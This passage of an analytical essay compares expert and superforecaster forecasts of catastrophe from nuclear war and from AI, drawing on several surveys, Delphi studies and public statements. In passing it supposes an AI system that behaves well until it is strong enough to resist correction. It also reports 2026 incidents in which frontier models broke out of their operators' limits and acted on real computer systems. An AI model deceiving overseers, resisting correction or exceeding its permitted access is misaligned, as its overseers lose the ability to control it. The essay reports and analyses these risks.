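The experts' answers also suggest that they see less danger in the next few years than a constant yearly rate implies. A catastrophe before 2030 would have to start with a deliberate, mistaken or accidental detonation. Multiplying the median probability of each type by the risk of catastrophe if it happened, then adding the results, gives about 0.45%, whereas a constant 0.25% a year would give 1.4% by 2030. Multiplying medians is crude, especially when a quarter of the experts put the chance of a deliberate detonation at 10% or more. Still, the 2.2% figure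 for the period to 2035 may overstate the risk the median expert saw.

The second questionnaire covered policies. Both groups' first choice was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median expert thought would cut the risk by 25% and the median superforecaster by 15%. Their second choice was "failsafe reviews", in which each state would look for ways its own systems could cause an unintended launch (20% and 10%). The median expert thought six general policies together would halve the risk, but gave each of the two favourites only a 15% chance of being adopted.

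Participants expected some much-debated reforms to help less. Most thought an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first would make no difference. About one in ten thought ending the president's sole authority to order a launch would increase the danger, because it could slow the response in a crisis and weaken deterrence. The abstract for *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a later seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, describes both ideas as relatively less important. The researchers acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards arms control. Few respondents came from East Asia or eastern Europe, and few had worked in government, so the survey includes little from people with direct experience of Russian, Chinese or North Korean decision-making.

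### How a crisis would escalate

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment took a narrower approach, asking how far particular crises would escalate. They held three one-day workshops in 2024, on American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, country specialists and expert forecasters. Each workshop used four scenarios set in 2029, and each scenario began with 25 deaths. In one, North Korea fires missiles at a South Korean air base where the United States is building a store for nuclear warheads.

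Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would climb each of five steps:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary detonates a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary strikes an American state with one.

They could also give probabilities for skipping steps. The third step included any detonation outside the adversary's own territory, even a demonstration over open sea.

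For one China scenario, estimates of the chance of a strike on an American state ranged from around one in a billion trillion to about 9%. The Carnegie researchers put little weight on the very smallest numbers, which probably all came from people who could not imagine it happening. But they point out that ordinary disagreements can produce large gaps. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance ends up at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1% chance ends up at one in ten billion, which is 100,000 times lower.

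They conclude that the uncertainty comes mainly from disagreement about how escalation works, rather than from a flaw in forecasting. Their best evidence is how participants divided probability among sixteen possible routes from the opening crisis to a strike on an American state. On average, participants put 70% to 75% of the probability on a single route, but every scenario produced at least five different favourites. In one North Korean scenario, one person was almost certain that such a strike would come straight after the opening crisis, while another was certain that it would come only after every step in order.

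They also disagreed about what would happen after the first nuclear use. In about two-thirds of cases, the estimates implied that the war would most likely stop at regional use by the adversary and that a strike on an American state was the least likely outcome. Some participants thought the original dispute would still shape events after the first use, and others thought it would hardly matter.

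Part of the spread may come from mistakes. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities even after practising, and errors at each step compound when the answers are multiplied together. However, the discussions support the researchers' explanation, since participants argued openly about questions such as whether a nuclear alert would come before or after heavy fighting. The researchers found no link between participants' fields and their estimates, but with so few people and such scattered answers, they could easily have missed a fivefold gap like the one in the 2024 survey.

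Carnegie's forecasts apply only once a serious crisis has begun, so converting them into yearly risks would require an estimate of how often such crises occur.

Forecasters can disagree widely even on a specific question about the near future. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon within the next month. Their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion. In an exchange about those forecasts, the nuclear expert Peter Scoblic objected to starting from a list of outcomes and treating each as equally likely, because the answer depends on how the list is drawn up. With two outcomes, "contained" and "large-scale war", the chance of large-scale war starts at one in two. Splitting "contained" into five outcomes (an accident, a single battlefield, one region of Ukraine, the whole country, and Ukraine with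 its neighbours) lowers that starting chance to one in six.

### What has changed since 2024

The newest polls of foreign policy experts ask them whether they expect a nuclear weapon to be used, without asking for a probability. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys strategists every year about the decade ahead. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reported that 48% of 357 respondents expected nuclear use within ten years, up from 37% a year earlier. By the end of 2025, the share had fallen to 22% of 447 respondents, according to *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026).

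These percentages can't be compared with the 5% and 1% in the 2024 survey. If every respondent thought the chance of nuclear use was 30%, none would say they expected it, and the result would be zero. Because respondents answer only yes or no, a small shift in belief can change many of their answers.

The share of the Atlantic Council's respondents who expected Russia to use a nuclear weapon fell from 26% to 15%, and the share for North Korea fell from 24% to 10%. Less fear about Ukraine may be part of the reason. When Ukraine's Democratic Initiatives Foundation polled 25 foreign policy experts in autumn 2025, 20 of them thought Russian nuclear use against Ukraine unlikely or impossible. But around 40% of the Atlantic Council's respondents still expected another world war within ten years, and the share who expected China to try to take Taiwan by force rose from 65% to 70%. The mix of respondents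 also changed between the two polls, so the large one-year drop in the nuclear forecasts is weak evidence that the danger halved.

Arms control has meanwhile deteriorated. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, according to Foreign Policy's *How Worried Should We Be About Nuclear War?* (2026). The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) put the world's stockpile at 12,241 weapons and reported that experts believed it was about to start growing. Williams and colleagues asked 25 experts about a successor to New START. They estimated that it had a 20% chance of happening and would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20% if it did.

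### From first use to extinction

A nuclear war would have to go through several stages to cause human extinction. Someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the war grows to hundreds or thousands of detonations. Enough of them hit cities for smoke to reach the upper atmosphere and dim the sun. Harvests fail so badly that the world can't feed itself even after rationing. Finally, every group of survivors dies, including those in places where food still grows. Experts know a fair amount about the politics of the first stage but have no precedent for the last.

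One very low estimate, from early 2024, reduces the sequence to three numbers. The first is a 1.31% yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war, which comes from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050. The second is a 4.22% chance that the world then produces too little food. The third is a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage causes extinction. Together they give

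$$0.0131 \times 0.0422 \times 0.000001 \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 5.5 chances in ten billion a year.

In the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 works out to about one in 100,000 a year, and the nuclear experts' to about one in 14,000. Ord's 0.1% over a century is also about one in 100,000 a year. These figures are roughly 17,000 to 130,000 times the low estimate.

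Almost all of that gap comes from the last number. The first two multiply to 0.055% a year, which is very close to the rate the tournament's superforecasters implied for the death of a tenth of humanity, and about half the nuclear experts' rate. A worldwide food shortage is not exactly the same event, but it is similar enough to show that the low estimate's figures for war and famine are not especially low. The tournament's medians imply that about one catastrophe in 54 (superforecasters) or one in 15 (nuclear experts) would end in extinction, compared with one in a million in the low estimate.

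The 4.22% is uncertain. It comes from a simulation that varied the number of weapons, the share aimed at cities and the soot each weapon would produce. The soot figures came from two teams of climate modellers and differ by a factor of nearly seventy. But even if the chance of a food shortage were 100%, the final estimate would rise only about 24-fold, which would close little of the gap.

The one-in-a-million figure has the weakest support. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of extinction in an ordinary year is about one in a million. The calculation applies that number to a year of worldwide famine after a nuclear war, when the chance must be higher unless famine adds nothing to the danger. Luke Oman, a co-author of one of the main nuclear winter studies, guessed that the chance of human extinction would be between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 after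 a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Using his range raises the yearly risk to between 5.5 in a billion and 5.5 in a hundred million, which is still at least 170 times lower than the superforecasters' figure.

There are good reasons to give this last step a low probability. Food would not run out everywhere at once. In the climate and crop modelling behind the calculation, Australia's output of major crops and fish in the second year was 24% above normal even in the 150-million-tonne case. Countries could also plant hardier crops or feed people the grain that now goes to animals.

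But a probability of one in a million is justified only if the reasoning behind it is almost certainly right. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument about survivors has a one in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and that extinction would then follow one time in 50. That possibility alone adds one in 50,000 to the probability, twenty times the original figure, so the chance of error may well matter more than the calculation. The higher estimates are not well supported either, since nobody in the tournament had a tested model of how the last survivors would die. The estimates for this step are mostly judgements about how much to trust an argument.

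### Eighty-one years without another nuclear attack

Many of the less worried experts in the 2024 survey pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the rule of three, 81 years without nuclear use suggest a yearly risk below about 4%. But at a constant risk of 1% a year, which most people would consider alarming, there would still have been a 44% chance of going that long without nuclear use.

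The 81-year record without a nuclear catastrophe is only weak evidence for choosing between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the 2024 survey. If the yearly risk were 0.25%, as the experts estimated, the chance of such a record would be about 82%. At the superforecasters' 0.05%, it would be 96%. The record therefore favours the superforecasters' estimate by a ratio of less than 1.2 to one. It would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to favour it by twenty to one.

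Warnings that did not come true are similarly weak evidence. In 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 non-proliferation and security experts how likely a nuclear attack was within ten years, and their median answer was 20%. No attack occurred, but the median forecast had given that outcome an 80% chance.

These calculations also treat every year since 1945 as a trial with the same odds, although the number of nuclear states, their weapons and their disputes have all changed. Close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis could add information, but only for someone who already has a view of how close they came to nuclear war. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that Russia had a 50% chance of using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew the troops, so the estimate was never tested.

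Another objection is that anyone looking back at the record will find that humanity survived, because only survivors can look. This objection applies to extinction, but only weakly to a war that kills ten million people, because billions would be left to record it.

There is the least historical evidence about the later stages. When the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, no other country had nuclear weapons and Japan did not know that they existed. No one has ever used a nuclear weapon against a country that could retaliate with its own, so there is no example of such an exchange stopping or spreading.

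## What AI experts forecast for the next five to twenty-five years

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no precedent comparable to Hiroshima, and the technology changes between surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute addresses the second problem by asking for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens. In the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public considered different scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

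The institute's summary doesn't give the number of the panel's 339 experts who answered this wave. The threshold for a catastrophe was the 2022 tournament's, more than 10% of humanity dead within five years, and the question covered catastrophes that AI causes. These are the experts' medians:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

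The fivefold difference between the rows holds for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one. The timing differs from the tournament's too. In 2022, AI experts expected the hazard to jump after 2030. In the rapid version of LEAP, the median expert's risk builds up at about 0.2 percentage points a year from now until 2050, and at half that pace afterwards, so there is no quiet period at the start. (Figures as round as 1%, 5% and 10% shouldn't carry much more analysis than this.)

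Each row gives the risk if one scenario comes true, so neither is an overall forecast. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a one in four chance, and the slow scenario the rest, would put the risk at about 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The gap between the rows doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a world in which AI outdoes people at nearly everything by 2030 would probably differ in other ways, such as how hard governments and companies were racing each other. The institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk.

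The LEAP forecasts are surprisingly low compared with the older ones. The tournament's AI experts, forecasting before ChatGPT existed, gave 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 without assuming anything about progress. The LEAP experts reach about the same level only when they assume rapid progress. The forecasts probably differ because the two exercises recruited different people, since four years of advances are unlikely to have made AI researchers calmer. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, while LEAP drew more widely on industry and academia.

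### Warnings, and disasters short of a catastrophe

Panel members disagreed about whether a disaster would become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing safeguards.

That argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that governments will be willing to act, which the panel thought fairly likely. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The second assumption is that the worst failures will resemble earlier,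 smaller ones closely enough for the safeguards to work. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would not produce those smaller failures first.

The panel did expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2035, which implies an overall chance by that year of about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. They most often had in mind AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

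Superforecasters gave far lower estimates than the experts for catastrophe and extinction in 2022, but their estimate here is higher, so they don't simply give low numbers to everything. The public's estimates are also higher than the experts' on some questions and lower on others. In the 2024 nuclear survey, Americans gave a median twice as high as the specialists'. For the AI harm event, the public's median was 35%, little more than half the experts'.

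The panel also feared harms other than deaths. The median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected this argued that AI would make surveillance, censorship and repression more effective. If such regimes proved permanent, they could amount to an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense, even with very few deaths.

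### What AI's share of the total leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert said 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI. The institute then divided each person's AI forecast by their forecast for all causes. AI's median share of catastrophic risk this century was about 67% assuming rapid progress and roughly 30% assuming slow progress.

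A catastrophe can have more than one cause, so the 67% is not necessarily a judgment that AI is a bigger danger than nuclear war. A person could think that most of the 67% consists of nuclear wars set off by faulty AI warning systems. If every catastrophe had exactly one cause, the 67% would imply that AI is the bigger danger, because nothing else could exceed 33%.

In the slow case, the experts' answers wouldn't establish whether AI ranks above nuclear war, even if the categories were clear-cut. The experts gave one answer for AI and one for all causes, which puts AI's share at 30% and leaves 70% for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. Nuclear war would rank above AI if it made up half of that remainder (35% to 30%), but below AI if it made up a fifth (14% to 30%).

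The experts seem to think AI's share of the total risk grows with rapid progress because AI becomes more dangerous, and they don't seem to expect that progress to make the rest of the world much safer. In the rapid case, AI accounts for 10 points of the 15% total, which leaves five points for other dangers. In the slow case, AI's 2% is about 30% of the total, so the total is near 7%, which again leaves about five points. These subtractions are only rough because medians don't strictly add up this way.

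### Eighteen risks above 10%

In June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues published much more alarming forecasts for a shorter period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports their three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The study covered 24 AI risks, which an earlier project had defined by sorting most of 1,725 documented risks into groups. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, by spreading probability over five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic.

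The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. With business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030. These five were among the highest:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
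|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception, weapons design and self-copying) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

All 24 risks stayed at 5% or above even with mitigations. The tournament's AI experts had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, about a sixtieth of the figure for dangerous capabilities.

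Much of the gap comes from how "catastrophic" is defined. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The tournament's death threshold was about 800 times as high. The financial threshold is even easier to reach in practice. It is the same $100 billion that the LEAP question used for a major harm event, which experts thought more likely than not by 2050.

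Fraud alone might come close to that scale. In 2025, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime. The median LEAP expert expected annual losses to reach $46 billion by 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. On the slow path, losses from 2026 to 2030 would total roughly $170 billion. If AI were responsible for three-fifths of that, and a panellist counted five years of separate frauds as one harm, it would qualify as a catastrophe on this scale even if nobody died. It is unclear whether panellists reasoned that way. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the anchors may not match, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

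The scale also has gaps. As the study describes it, the level below catastrophic covers losses from $100 million to $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no obvious place. Saeri and colleagues point out that small changes to these anchors could move a risk across the 10% line, which they chose only as a reference point for comparing risks.

The percentages are also panel means, whereas the tournament and LEAP report medians. The two can differ widely. If four experts in five gave dangerous capabilities a 5% chance and the fifth gave 87.5%, the mean would be 21.5% and the median 5%, though the real answers were surely less lopsided. The study's 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how much the mean might shift with a different draw of similar experts. It doesn't show how far the mean is from the median, or whether such experts are right.

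Another mistake is to combine the risks. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely within five years. But the same event can fall under several headings. The study's example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all the ratings reflected the same few disasters, the chance of at least one could be little more than 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

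Publicity for the study was less careful. MIT Sloan, whose researchers worked on the study, ran a summary with a heading that placed catastrophic AI risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The study does make a version of this claim, since many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. But engineers apply such thresholds to estimates with some track record, and Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), opens by calling AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. That statement is based on ratings of each sector's vulnerability on a five-point scale, not on probabilities.

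The study is better evidence about which AI risks its panel worried about, though agreement was limited there too. All the experts could choose any three risks as their top concerns, and only 26.8% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that list but twentieth by severity. Panelists apparently worry about risks outside their field that the specialists consider milder, or about something the severity scale did not measure.

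### What national security officials expect

Most of these experts study or build AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, instead surveyed people who would have to respond if something went wrong. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 practitioners, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Among the practitioners, 87% had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the work.

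The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Answers clustered towards the two ends of the range, so relatively few respondents chose a figure near the median.

The same people gave much lower odds of disaster. Only one in four put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more, so the median must be below 10%. Many evidently think AI could escape human control without causing a global catastrophe. The two views are consistent if "outside human control" includes fairly limited events. It may have to include them, because in July and August 2026 several companies and agencies disclosed incidents in which a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) broke out of the limits its operators had set and acted against real computer systems. Someone who takes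 the phrase literally could argue that the event has already happened. A 33% chance of such an incident is a very different claim from a 33% chance of disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put most emphasis on comparing the risk people expected with the risk they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% rated the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they considered acceptable. Elsewhere in the report, they write that most respondents believe present risk exceeds their own threshold. The 61% figure doesn't support that claim, because it includes people whose expected and acceptable risks were equal, and because the catastrophe forecasts extended decades ahead.

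The main results from the survey's section on nuclear weapons concern attitudes. Respondents leaned against putting AI into nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. They most feared an accident, more than an enemy's deliberate use of AI. Across military uses in general, the danger they ranked highest was that AI would speed up decisions too much for humans to stay in command.

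In their foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, explain that policy has kept AI out of the decision to launch, while the armed forces are bringing it into sensors, warning systems and the tools that advise commanders. In a crisis, a human would still give the order, but might do so within minutes, based on a warning that an AI had produced. The practitioners worry about what might raise the chance of a mistaken launch before 2030, which the nuclear experts put at 1.3% in 2024.

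Sixty-three percent of respondents expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and take this as a sign that different communities expect the same leap. Agreement between such surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if the communities were independent. More than 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they had probably read the same forecasts. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and Tkeshelashvili also co-authored the Delphi study, many of whose named authors sat on its panel.

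### Researchers who would slow down

Surveys can also ask AI researchers what they want to happen. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result is hard to use as evidence about catastrophe because "slowing or stopping" groups people who would like a few more months of testing with people who want the work to end. The majority also means little without knowing which researchers took part, since those already worried about the pace have more reason to answer a survey about it.

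Even with a perfect sample, asking researchers whether they want to slow AI development wouldn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher might want to slow down because of job losses or misinformation and think extinction absurd. Another might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% but oppose slowing down because they expect less careful developers to get there first. Beliefs about whether AI development can be stopped also matter. In an earlier survey of AI researchers covered by Tech Brew (2025), those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks.

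In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies made a more cautious request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, both signed. The signatories wanted the option to buy time, and said that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Signing doesn't commit anyone to using that option. The number of signatures isn't a survey result, because it doesn't show how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign.

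### The nuclear and AI forecasts side by side

The table below puts the main forecasts together with those from the 2022 tournament and the 2024 nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues.

| Danger | Outcome | Horizon | Group | Figure and statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | More than 10 million killed within five years | By 2045 | 110 nuclear experts (Williams and colleagues) | 5%, median |
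| Nuclear | More than 10 million killed within five years | By 2045 | 41 superforecasters (Williams and colleagues) | 1%, median |
| Nuclear | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2030; by 2050 | 13 nuclear experts (2022 tournament) | 1%; 3.4%, medians |
| AI | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2030; by 2050 | 30 AI experts (2022 tournament) | 0.35%; 5%, medians |
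| AI | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years, if progress is slow | By 2030; by 2050 | LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.08%; 1%, medians |
| AI | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years, if progress is rapid | By 2030; by 2050 | LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 1%; 5%, medians |
| AI | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 62%, median |
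| AI | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | By late 2030 | Delphi panel (Saeri and colleagues) | 21.5%, mean |
| AI | AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | National security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 33%, median |

Two of the 5% figures are not directly comparable because they refer to different death tolls. The nuclear experts of 2024 gave a 5% chance of ten million deaths by 2045. The LEAP experts gave a 5% chance, if progress is rapid, that a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people, would die by 2050. The nuclear experts' figure for 820 million deaths by 2045 must be below 5%, unless they think every war that kills ten million people would go on to kill 820 million.

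Which risk ranks higher depends on what share of nuclear wars that kill ten million people would go on to kill a tenth of humanity. If the nuclear experts' yearly rate of 0.25% holds from mid-2026 to the end of 2050, the chance of a war that kills ten million is about 6%. About one in six such wars would have to kill a tenth of humanity to match the LEAP experts' 1% for slow AI progress, and about five in six to match their 5% for rapid progress. For the period to the end of 2030, the shares are about one in fourteen and nine in ten, respectively.

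If AI progress is slow, nuclear war ranks as the greater risk on fairly modest assumptions about escalation and famine. If progress is rapid, it does so only if nearly every ten-million-death war turns into a worldwide disaster. People who disagree about the ranking may therefore disagree only about how soot from a nuclear war would affect harvests, or only about how capable AI will be in 2030. The fractions are rough because they combine medians from two different groups, and because the nuclear experts' answers about specific triggers suggested a lower risk in the next few years than a constant rate implies.

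Even if the questions about nuclear war and AI used the same thresholds and dates, comparing the median answers could misrepresent how people rank the two risks. For example, three people might give nuclear war 1%, 3% and 9%, and give AI 2%, 4% and 0%, in the same order. The median would be higher for nuclear war (3%) than for AI (2%), even though two of the three consider AI the greater risk. To avoid this, researchers have to compare each person's two answers before they summarise the group.

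The Delphi figures are even less suitable for subtraction. They are means, they use a low threshold, and they count some nuclear dangers as AI risks. The study's category of weapons and cyberattacks covers the use of AI to develop or enhance weapons, including nuclear weapons. An expert who feared an AI-assisted nuclear attack would therefore have raised both the 21% figure for that category and a forecast of nuclear war.

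## Public statements and spending priorities of existential-risk organisations

Researchers and organisations also reveal their views on AI and nuclear war by signing statements, issuing warnings and choosing what to fund. People who sign a statement agree to its wording, each for their own reasons, and nobody records how many others read it and declined. Signatories are named, however, while survey answers are usually published anonymously, which prevents readers from asking a respondent to explain an estimate or checking what that person thought five years earlier. Although sincere people are often wrong, a named signature on an alarming statement is decent evidence of sincerity, because the researcher risks embarrassment if the statement proves foolish.

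### What "alongside" commits a signatory to

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, published the one-sentence statement on extinction from AI in May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is only 22 words long, which helps explain why people who agree on little else signed it. Some of them would not have signed if it had made any further claim, such as a date or a proposed law.

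Anyone who signs the statement in good faith accepts that AI could cause human extinction and that reducing the danger deserves priority worldwide. They need only think the probability is high enough to justify the effort. A signatory may expect the danger in 2030 or 2090, and may fear terrorists with AI-designed viruses more than a system that escapes control.

The statement places AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" without ranking them. The outcomes also differ in severity, since the AI risk it names is extinction, while most people might survive a nuclear war. A superforecaster who gave the 2022 tournament's median answers for 2100 (0.38% for extinction from AI and 4% for a nuclear catastrophe) could sign it without contradiction. So could someone who shared Ord's view that AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.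 The statement therefore does not show that experts consider AI as dangerous as nuclear war.

The statement's list of eminent signatories is enough to refute the idea that only people on the fringe of the field worry about extinction, but it can't establish what share of AI researchers agree.

### Bodies with roots in nuclear policy

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. Since 1947 it has published the Doomsday Clock, a clock face on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 its experts moved the hands to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, from 89 seconds a year earlier. In its 2026 statement, reposted on a health information forum in HIFA's *Doomsday Clock* (2026), the Bulletin blames Russia, China, the United States and other major countries for becoming more "aggressive, adversarial, and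 nationalistic". The setting reflects dangers including nuclear war, climate change, AI and biological disaster.

The Doomsday Clock gives a single time, so readers can't tell from it which of these dangers is largest or how much of the four-second move toward midnight is due to AI. The time doesn't translate into a probability either. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 because the Bulletin didn't reset it during those two weeks, whereas an estimate of the chance of war in the coming month should have jumped. The setting is better understood as a committee's view of whether governments are managing these dangers better or worse than before.

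The Federation of American Scientists, also founded by atomic scientists in 1945, now sees AI mainly as something that worsens older dangers. In its *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett, who began her career in nuclear non-proliferation, writes that AI has "supercharged" the nuclear threat and others. She describes an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology, cyberspace and military decisions. The project's main conclusion was that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks, and how they interact, as well as adding a new category.

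The Global Challenges Foundation takes a similar position but defines the AI danger more narrowly. Its report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. The last category has little to do with the fear that a superhuman system will seize power. The Global Governance Forum's commentary on the report, also titled *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, describes one way the military dangers combine, with AI-enabled cyber tools and ageing nuclear command systems together making a miscalculation more likely.

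*Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), an announcement by the research network Future Earth, acknowledges that the five risks differ in probability. The differences are large because the list includes asteroids, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from all natural hazards by 2100 at about 0.004%. A place on the list therefore can't mean that the foundation thinks a disaster is likely.

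Organisations that grew out of effective altruism more often treat AI as a danger in its own right. 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, though it still publishes a profile of nuclear weapons. Some of the contrast with the older bodies comes from how they classify risks that involve both technologies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faulty AI warning systems raise the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.25% to 0.30%. A nuclear analyst might record the whole 0.30% as nuclear risk, made worse by technology. An AI analyst might count the extra 0.05 percentage points as AI risk, since the added wars would not happen without AI. The two analysts would then publish different totals for each danger even though they agree on how likely every outcome is.

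The disagreement is partly about how risks are classified, but also about whether there will soon be AI systems that could pursue their aims without nuclear weapons. If AI is dangerous only because it makes nuclear war more likely, then dismantling warheads or keeping AI out of command systems would deal with much of the problem. Neither would help against a system that didn't need nuclear weapons. The lists and clock settings contain almost nothing that would help settle whether such systems are coming soon.

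### The Lancet Commission's extinction class

On 11 October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* presented 17 threats to human health this century. It classed only two of them, nuclear conflict followed by famine and the malicious use of AI, as potential causes of human extinction by 2100. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the co-chair, Natalia Kanem, describing the risk as "non-zero". *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), an article on the news site bdnews24, reports that the commission considered both risks low and that an editorial in the journal warned of an apocalypse.

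"Non-zero" covers an enormous range, including the very low nuclear estimate of about five chances in ten billion a year. The Commission did apply some minimum, because it left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes as too unlikely before 2100. It excluded "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, for a different reason. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, explains that nobody has created it yet and that the researchers thought it too early to put numbers on the danger. The extinction class therefore contains threats that the Commission judged both possible and ready to assess, not necessarily the likeliest ways for humanity to die out.

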